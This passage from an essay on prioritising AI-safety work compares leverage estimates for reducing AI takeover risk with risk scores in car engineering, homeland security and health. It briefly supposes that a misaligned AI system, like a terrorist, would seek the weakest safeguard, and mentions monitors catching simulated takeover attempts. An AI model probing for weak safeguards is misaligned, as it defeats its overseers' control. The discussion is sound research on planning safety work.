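They should also favour different work. A new method that lowered the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points would be worth 0.02 to the first planner and only 0.005 to the second. If the second planner assigns low stakes because they expect the future to be poor even without a takeover, that planner has more reason to work on improving the future.

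Averaging the two planners' estimates of each factor can also mislead. The average stakes are 125 and the average reduction is 0.00075, which multiply to 0.094, more than either planner believes. Geometric means avoid this because they preserve the product. The geometric mean of 200 and 50 is 100, and that of 0.0003 and 0.0012 is 0.0006, so the result is again 0.06, though this doesn't show which planner is right about either factor.

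In Forethought's note on timelines, Taylor's and MacAskill's multipliers for 2035 differ fourfold. Publishing the factors makes such disagreements visible, whereas ratios between dates alone would have hidden this one.

### Reusing a figure for another actor, project or budget

A leverage figure applies to one kind of work, done by one kind of person or organisation, on top of a given amount of existing effort. The best date to focus on can therefore differ between funders and experienced researchers, as the earlier comparison of timelines showed.

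Workers are also less interchangeable than dollars, since a policy negotiator can't easily replace an engineer. If a field has fifty engineers and no negotiators, the next engineer may add little and the first negotiator a great deal. An average figure for "one more person" would then overstate the engineer's contribution and understate the negotiator's.

Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, which first appeared in Multiplier, gives a leverage figure that fits some projects better than others. Its multiplier of 3 for work before 2029 combines two advantages: fewer people are doing the work now, and the work is easier to target. According to a footnote, a master's degree loses mainly the first advantage, because it is a flexible investment. Research on a distant scenario loses both, because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

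The figure of 3 therefore fits the research better than it fits the degree. If the two advantages contribute equally, the right figure for the degree is the square root of 3, or about 1.7. That is still above the 1.2 needed to rule out the degree, but checking this requires separating the two advantages.

A leverage figure for work on preventing takeover may also rank the dates in the wrong order for work on improving the future. Greenblatt took this possibility seriously in his reply to *Broad Timelines*.

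The value of a project can also change as it matures. When the charity GiveDirectly began giving cash to very poor households, it was testing an idea that could eventually help more than a billion people. Once development agencies knew about it, further payments mainly helped the people who received them. Likewise, the first trial of a new method for supervising AI may be worth far more than the tenth, even if both cost the same.

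The size of the budget matters because returns usually diminish. In the worked example, one unit of effort lowers the risk in slow takeoff by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by 200 units gives a reduction of 20 points, which is impossible when the risk is only 10%.

Suppose instead that people have already put 20 units of effort into each scenario and that returns are logarithmic. A further *n* units then lower the risk in slow takeoff by

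0.1 × 20 × ln(1 + *n*/20) percentage points

For 200 units, the result is 4.8 points. After allowing for probability, the work is worth about 4.4 points. Multiplying the value of the first unit by 200 would give 18.2.

The best use of the next unit also changes as spending grows. Slow takeoff starts with about five times the weight of fast takeoff (0.091 against 0.018), but after about 81 more units go to slow takeoff, the two are equal and the planner should divide further spending between them. With 200 units, the best split is about 180 for slow takeoff and 20 for fast. This split gains less than 2% more than spending everything on slow takeoff. In this case, using the single figure badly overstates the total benefit but still leads to a nearly optimal choice.

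The 81 units can come from anyone. If many organisations rely on the same published figure and all shift towards the slow-takeoff scenario, together they will use up the advantage, so each needs to know what the others plan to do.

### Broad stakes and narrow effort

People who calculate leverage from importance, tractability and neglectedness often estimate the stakes for a whole problem but count only the work done under that problem's name. For instance, someone assessing "improving institutional decision-making" might estimate how much better the world would be if its most important institutions made wiser decisions, but count only the people who use that phrase to describe their jobs. Auditors, civil service trainers and many others also improve decisions, so the field is much less neglected than it appears.

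Suppose that 100 person-years of existing work bear on the takeover risk in the fast-takeoff scenario, and that doubling this work would lower the risk by 4.2 percentage points. With logarithmic returns, the next person-year lowers it by about 0.06 points, which is the leverage figure in the worked example. Now suppose that only ten of those person-years are labeled "fast-takeoff safety". A planner who uses ten in the calculation but keeps the 4.2 points will get a leverage of 0.6, and will give fast takeoff twice as much weight as slow takeoff instead of a fifth as much.

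A planner could use either the broad or the narrow definition, as long as the same one applies to both the benefit and the effort. If the ten labelled person-years are typical, doubling them would lower the risk by about 0.42 points, and dividing by ten instead of 100 then gives the original 0.06.

Several habits make a problem look more neglected than it is:

- **Counting one method:** a planner includes technical research but forgets regulation, public campaigns or ordinary engineering that reduces the same risk.
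- **Counting familiar people:** someone inside a small community may not know about work in other countries or industries.
- **Ignoring the past:** others may already have tried the approach and abandoned it.
- **Ignoring the future:** a problem that is becoming more prominent will attract more effort, possibly in time to make a difference.

A common comparison in AI safety has several of these faults. People point out that companies invest billions of dollars in AI while very few people work on making it safe. The count of safety workers often covers only technical research on catastrophic risk by people with a particular set of concerns. It leaves out work on making AI reliable and efforts to regulate it. Research on catastrophic risk may still be neglected, but the comparison doesn't measure by how much.

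Comparisons of spending can also mislead if they cover only one country or one year. If the United States accounted for most of the spending on one problem but little on another, the American ratio would differ greatly from the global one. Current spending is a poor guide for comparing fast and slow takeoff because far more of the work on slow takeoff may still be to come.

A definition can also be too narrow. Suppose a charity could help any of a million equally poor people at the same cost. If a planner defines one of them, who has received no aid, as a separate "problem", that problem is completely neglected and its ratio of importance to existing effort is infinite, even though helping that person costs no less than helping anyone else. Defenders of the framework regard this as an extreme case, and comparisons between similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes, don't usually have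 this flaw.

A narrow definition is sometimes right, however. Work on nuclear war as a whole might receive a reasonable amount of money while work on surviving a nuclear winter receives almost none. A planner can treat nuclear winter as its own problem, as long as the stakes include only the harm this work could prevent. Similarly, a new technique can open up opportunities in a crowded field, as fracking did for natural gas. Earlier spending still counts, because it has used up some of the easier opportunities.

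### Illusions of tractability

Even with consistent boundaries, planners can overestimate how much of a problem an approach can solve. More money for alignment research, for example, might never bring the risk of takeover close to zero, because some developers could ignore the results.

Kwa's baseline, under which each doubling of resources solves 10% of a problem, doesn't account for this limit. Applied to the 60% risk in fast takeoff, it implies that doubling the resources for technical research would lower the risk by six percentage points. If technical research can affect only a fifth of the risk, the reduction is 1.2 points. The planner can correct for this by setting the exposed loss at 12, the part that research could affect, instead of 60. Leaving the method unspecified doesn't avoid the problem, since the money will eventually fund some particular method with its own limit.

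Planners can also inflate a score by broadening the problem. For example, a planner could redefine a programme to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 people in a war zone whom it cannot reach. Its importance rises about a thousandfold, and it looks just as neglected as before. If the planner then applies Kwa's rule that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, the score rises at least tenfold, even though the programme still vaccinates the same 100 people.

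This can happen to AI scenarios without any intention to mislead. Someone might broaden "preparing for a slow takeoff" to include the ideal use of every galaxy that humanity could reach, which raises the stakes from 130 to, say, 130,000. Cutting the risk reduction by a factor of 100, from 0.001 to 0.00001, seems like a generous allowance for the added difficulty, but leverage still rises from 0.13 to 1.3. If nobody has a plan for allocating galaxies, the work hasn't changed, so its leverage should still be 0.13.

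The hundredfold range is least reliable when the problems differ greatly in breadth. It is safer to compare sub-problems of similar size and ask where the money would go. If a broad field contains ten sub-problems and only one is tractable, a unit of effort that gains 0.1 on that one gains 0.01 on average when funders spread their money at random across all ten. Funders who can identify the tractable one should estimate its leverage directly.

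Some broad work, such as a study of how governments make decisions in a crisis, could help with several AI risks at once. A planner who looked at each risk separately would miss part of its value. This is a reason to assess such studies as a group, but not to assume that every project in the field has the same benefit.

Critics also worry that these calculations only turn a person's existing opinion into a number. The danger is greatest for broad or speculative problems, because the planner has so much freedom in choosing definitions and inputs. Planners can guard against this by changing the inputs to see how much the answer changes, or by estimating the same quantity with a completely different method, such as judging what a team of 30 people could achieve in three years.

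### The case for a single figure

A planner choosing between two uses of the same resources only needs to compare their expected benefits. A project with stakes of 200 and a risk reduction of 0.0003 is as good as one with stakes of 50 and a reduction of 0.0012. If the planner can estimate the benefit directly, calculating the total size of the problem and the amount of existing effort may be unnecessary. A direct estimate also doesn't have to assume diminishing returns.

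The economist Lant Pritchett used this kind of reasoning to compare research on economic growth with a programme that directly helped poor households. The programme produced about $1,720 of benefit for every $1,000 spent. He estimated that employing all the world's economists for 50 years had cost about $300 billion, and that China's change of economic policy had produced an extra $14 trillion. If economists had made that change four percentage points more likely, their work was worth $560 billion, or about $1,870 for every $1,000 spent.

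Pritchett didn't need to know how large world poverty was or how much people were already spending on it, but he still multiplied the value of an outcome by a change in its probability, which are the two factors of leverage. His example supports leaving out some steps of the importance, tractability and neglectedness calculation, but not replacing the $14 trillion and the four points with a single number, especially since the conclusion reverses if economists contributed less than about 3.7 points.

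Two projects that lower takeover risk in the same scenario have the same stakes, so a planner can compare them by their risk reductions alone.

A planner can also compare projects directly, without calculating either factor. One way is to ask what doubling the current work on catastrophic AI risk would achieve, which might mean adding around 400 full-time staff. Allowing for some diminishing returns, the new staff might produce 50% to 100% as much in a year as the existing field does. The planner then has to judge what the field's last year of work was worth, which may be easier than estimating that work's effect on the probability of takeover.

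Experiments suggest that such judgements are unreliable. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* describes how six researchers in the effective altruism community each spent one to two hours rating 15 very different research documents, using an app that showed them two at a time and combined their answers. The results varied widely between researchers. They also varied when the same researcher answered similar comparisons posed in different ways, so differences in values or knowledge can't fully explain the variation.

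In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine large grants. He thought the procedures might be useful for quick evaluations and for identifying disagreements. For weighty decisions, he recommended slower methods, such as explicitly modelling how a grant would lead to its intended effect.

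The other argument for a single figure is that every extra guess adds noise. If a planner's estimates of the stakes and the risk reduction are each typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. With four such estimates, the typical error is a factor of nine. A direct estimate would be better than either calculation if it were typically wrong by a factor of four, but worse than both if it were typically wrong by a factor of ten.

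Forecasting research suggests that splitting an estimate into parts helps on some problems but not others. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated unknown quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Multiplying parts improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not for six others. An early study discussed in the same paper, which asked people how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, suggested that multiplying parts helps most when people are very unsure of the answer.

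Leverage is uncertain and often combines very large stakes with a tiny change in probability, so it resembles the nine problems more than the six. The comparison is limited, though, because someone estimating film sales may know roughly how many people owned cameras, while nobody has comparable knowledge of the value of the long-run future.

Two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested a different kind of splitting. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions by giving either a direct probability or separate probabilities that depended on a related event. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Mathematically combining them reduced random errors.

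This method is closer to dividing the future into scenarios than to separating stakes from tractability. Independent errors partly cancel when a planner takes a weighted average over scenarios, but the errors accumulate when a planner multiplies factors. The experiments are therefore better evidence for estimating fast and slow takeoff separately than for splitting the leverage of each into stakes and tractability.

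The evidence on forecasting future events is weaker. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* examines estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The method is common, but several critics have argued that it reliably underestimates the event's probability. For example, multiplying ten steps that each have a 90% chance gives 35%, but the true chance could be much higher if success at the early steps makes the later ones nearly certain. A planner who splits a risk reduction into many steps may underestimate tractability in the same way.

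A single leverage figure is safest when a planner is choosing once between similar projects and has direct evidence of what each achieves. For example, an engineer choosing between two monitoring systems for the same company can compare how many simulated takeover attempts each catches for the same cost. The stakes are the same for both systems, so a more detailed calculation would probably add only noise.

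A foundation dividing its money between fast and slow takeoff scenarios for the next five years can rank its options by a single leverage figure, but it needs the stakes, the risk and the expected risk reduction to recalculate that figure when any of them changes. The stakes may differ between the scenarios, the foundation's estimates of the risk will change, and its own spending will reduce the value of the next grant. It also has no record of past AI takeovers against which to check a direct estimate of the figure.

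## Combined risk scores in engineering, security and health

Engineers, security analysts and health planners have used combined figures to decide which problems to tackle first. Like the exposed loss, these figures leave out how much the next unit of effort would achieve. Critics in each field objected that the figures couldn't support the decisions people based on them.

### Engineering: the risk priority number

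In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail and decides which to deal with. Carmakers have used it since the late 1960s. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to catch before it reaches the customer). Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

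Very different failures can get the same number, as in this invented example:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Trim rattles | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

John Bowles, a reliability engineer, published a critique of the method in 2003. The journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), lists four flaws, including that dissimilar failures can receive identical scores and that the scale has gaps. According to Quality Digest, the 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct values, which are unevenly spaced. The two highest are 1,000 and 900.

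The most basic flaw is that the ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings can rank failures wrongly. Suppose each extra point of occurrence means five times as many failures, and that half of failures go undetected at a detection rating of 5 and 80% at a rating of 8. Two failures have a severity of 5. The first has an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 5, for a score of 150. The second has an occurrence of 4 and a detection of 8, for a score of 160. The second ranks higher, although the first results in about 16 times as many faulty products reaching customers.

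The remaining flaw Bowles identifies is that small changes in the ratings have uneven effects on the score. Lowering the occurrence rating by one point halves the brake score, from 60 to 30, but lowers the trim score by only a fifth, from 60 to 48. If each point represents a fivefold difference in failure rate, each fix prevents 80% of the failures it addresses, so the drop in the score is a poor measure of what a fix achieves.

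Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, had already proposed a way to rank failures without converting qualitative ratings into arbitrary numbers. Standards bodies moved more slowly. In 2009, SAE International, which sets engineering standards, played down the practice of acting mainly on failures whose score passed a threshold. The larger change came in 2019, when the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the score with "action priority" tables. AIAG and VDA (2019) explained that the old score weighted each factor equally and couldn't distinguish between different combinations of ratings that multiply to 80. SAE International added the new method to its own standard, *J1739*, in 2021.

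Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that the table gives one of three rankings. Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. With only three rankings for 1,000 combinations, many dissimilar failures still get the same ranking. The table also doesn't compare the cost or effectiveness of possible fixes, so teams have to do that separately.

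These criticisms show that the score can mislead, but not how often it led to unsafe cars. According to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020), the older approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score, so a team following the rules would not have ignored the brakes.

Carmakers use another method for hazards caused by faults in electronic systems. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate the severity of possible injuries, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and the controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid harm). They use a table to convert these ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorous development must be. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management.

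The table keeps the ratings separate but still behaves like a formula. A hazard in the worst class on all three ratings gets level D, and moving one class down on any one of them gives level C. One class of severity therefore counts as much as one class of exposure. AIAG and VDA objected to this equal weighting in the risk priority number. It is easier to defend here because each main class of exposure and controllability differs from the next by about a factor of ten, so moving down a class roughly divides the risk by ten.

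Controllability describes what a driver can do once a fault has occurred, so it is part of the risk rather than a measure of tractability.

Carmakers can check their estimates against thousands of similar parts. The 2019 process also has teams confirm that their fixes worked, as VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) describes. Nobody can check an estimated 60% risk of AI takeover this way, so a more detailed rating table would not make the estimate more reliable.

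### Security: threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) needed to decide which places to protect. It often used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a method for infrastructure operators that calculates risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage it would do.

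The same formula works well for floods. The threat is a high river, the vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails, and the consequence is the damage to buildings. A weak levee doesn't make the river more likely to rise. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the department's models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art, partly because analysts had compared predictions with what happened.

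Unlike natural hazards, terrorists look for weak defenses. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that multiplying these three factors does not adjust for correlations between them. An invented example shows how much this can matter. An attacker will strike whichever of two railway stations is easier to attack, and a successful attack on either would kill 100 people. The defender can lower the attacker's chance of success by a total of 40 percentage points across the two stations.

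| Defence | Chance of success at station 1 | Chance of success at station 2 | Target | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 1 | 80 |
| All at station 1 | 40% | 70% | 2 | 70 |
| Equal split | 60% | 50% | 1 | 60 |
| Stations made equally hard | 55% | 55% | Either | 55 |

At first, station 1 has a risk score of 80 and station 2 a score of zero, because the attacker has no reason to target it. A defender who treats the threat as fixed would spend everything on station 1 and expect 40 deaths, but the attacker would switch to station 2 and the true figure would be 70. Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. In this example, that method leads to the last row.

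The National Research Council accepted that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that account for the links between the factors, and then multiply them. But it concluded that multiplication can't represent feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes the others.

Defenders can make mistakes even if their estimates are secret and initially correct. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Because B looks better to the attacker, the conventional analysis recommends defending only against B.

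If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't and the attacker switches to A. Defending against both then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. If the attacker can't learn anything useful, defending only against B is correct. The right decision therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, which the formula doesn't include.

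Brown and Cox also give hypothetical records of past attacks in which the overall success rates point to the wrong defence:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 46% | 11% |
| Elite attackers | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% | 10% |

Both groups of attackers succeeded more often with attack B, but attack A looks four times as dangerous overall because elite attackers had nearly always chosen it. If the defender guards against A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

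*Danger Zone*, an article on terrorism risk, questions one part of this critique, arguing that attackers can exploit a defender's probabilities only if they know how the defender assigns them. It also warns against giving up on probabilities altogether. The first point is a fair reply to examples in which attackers read the defender's estimates, but not to the example of plans A and B, where the attacker only has to investigate a target.

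Cox's other main objection would apply even if attackers never adapted. The formula ranks targets by the size of the risk, but a defender has to choose among ways to reduce it. A target with a risk of 80 may have no affordable defence, while a lock might remove most of the risk at a target with a risk of 20. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to critics, points out that the formula omits the risk reduction that different combinations of measures would achieve. The combinations matter because protecting one place can be worth more if another is also protected, as at the two stations.

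Some systems score risk-reduction measures themselves. *Improving Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications* (Cox, 2009) discusses one that calculated how much different sets of measures would reduce risk at US Navy facilities. Cox considered it a useful starting point but warned that such scores can still mislead if they ignore effects on other sites.

*Homeland Security* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the model DHS used for about $1.7 billion in grants to states and urban areas in fiscal year 2007 gave every one of them a vulnerability score of 1.0. Vulnerability therefore had no effect on the ranking, although the formula appeared to include it. A year later, GAO noted that DHS had not acted on its recommendation to measure differences in vulnerability.

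The National Academies' *The Path Forward*, a chapter of the 2010 review, found that DHS sometimes multiplied the factors and sometimes added them, so nobody could compare the results. It recommended replacing the product with the looser statement that risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. This statement organised the information but left the method of combining it to further research. Problems with the scores persisted, and in 2018 GAO reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, had not analysed its grant model enough to determine how changes to it would affect the scores, and had not arranged an independent external review.

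Terrorism is a closer comparison for AI takeover than faulty car parts are, because a misaligned AI system, like a terrorist, might look for the weakest safeguard. But security analysts have records of past attacks and can study how attackers choose targets, while someone modelling an AI system's best response also has to guess its abilities and goals. Cox's alternative would make those guesses explicit, but they could still be wrong.

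### Health: the burden of disease

Health researchers measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years, which are the sum of the years of life lost to early death and the years lived in poor health, with the latter weighted by severity. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez led the first Global Burden of Disease study in the early 1990s. Its estimates allowed governments to compare conditions that kill people with conditions that mainly disable them.

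In *Calculating the global burden of disease*, the British health economist Williams (1999) asked whether it was time for a strategic reappraisal of the whole approach. Gavin Mooney and Virginia Wiseman continued the argument in 2000. The economists objected that a health service setting priorities needs to know what additional spending would achieve, and the total burden of a disease doesn't show this.

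With invented numbers:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost each year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of the burden that the next $10 million removes | 0.05% | 10% |
| Healthy years saved | 500 | 5,000 |

Disease A has 20 times the burden of disease B, but the same money does ten times as much good against disease B. This could be because disease A has no effective treatment, or because the health service has already treated everyone who is easy to reach.

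A disease's burden can also be small because spending on it has worked. Suppose a vaccination programme keeps a disease's burden at 1,000 healthy years lost, and without the programme it would rise to 500,000. A government that moved the programme's money to diseases with larger burdens could lose far more healthy years than it gained. Similarly, a low takeover risk in an AI scenario may depend on safety work that the planner assumes other people will do.

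Murray and Lopez published a reply to Williams in 2000. Defenders of burden estimates treat them as one input to decisions, along with evidence about what treatments cost and achieve. The World Bank used them this way in 1993, when it recommended packages of cost-effective treatments. Comparable estimates can also draw attention to neglected conditions and show whether a country's health is improving.

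A disease's burden affects the value of some work on it. A research project that removed 1% of the burden of whichever disease it studied would save 10,000 healthy years for disease A and 500 for disease B. Anyone who ranks the diseases by burden alone is assuming that money removes the same share of each disease's burden.

The economists' objection shows that this assumption can fail, but not how much health any country lost by relying on burden rankings. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare the results of decisions based on the rankings with what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

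In health, no new score replaced the burden of disease. OHE (2002), a review of disability-adjusted life years, discusses burden and cost-effectiveness analysis as separate decision aids, and notes that the estimates are expensive and slow to produce. *Evidence and information for health policy*, an article on Australian health research, says neighbouring countries pursue research on both burden and cost-effectiveness to make their health systems more efficient.

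Health planners can often measure the second row of the table by running a trial or comparing districts that received a treatment with districts that didn't. If the 10% estimate for disease B were ten times too high, the money would do equal good spent on either disease. A trial could reveal this before a government spent much more, but nobody can run such a trial on the risk of AI takeover.
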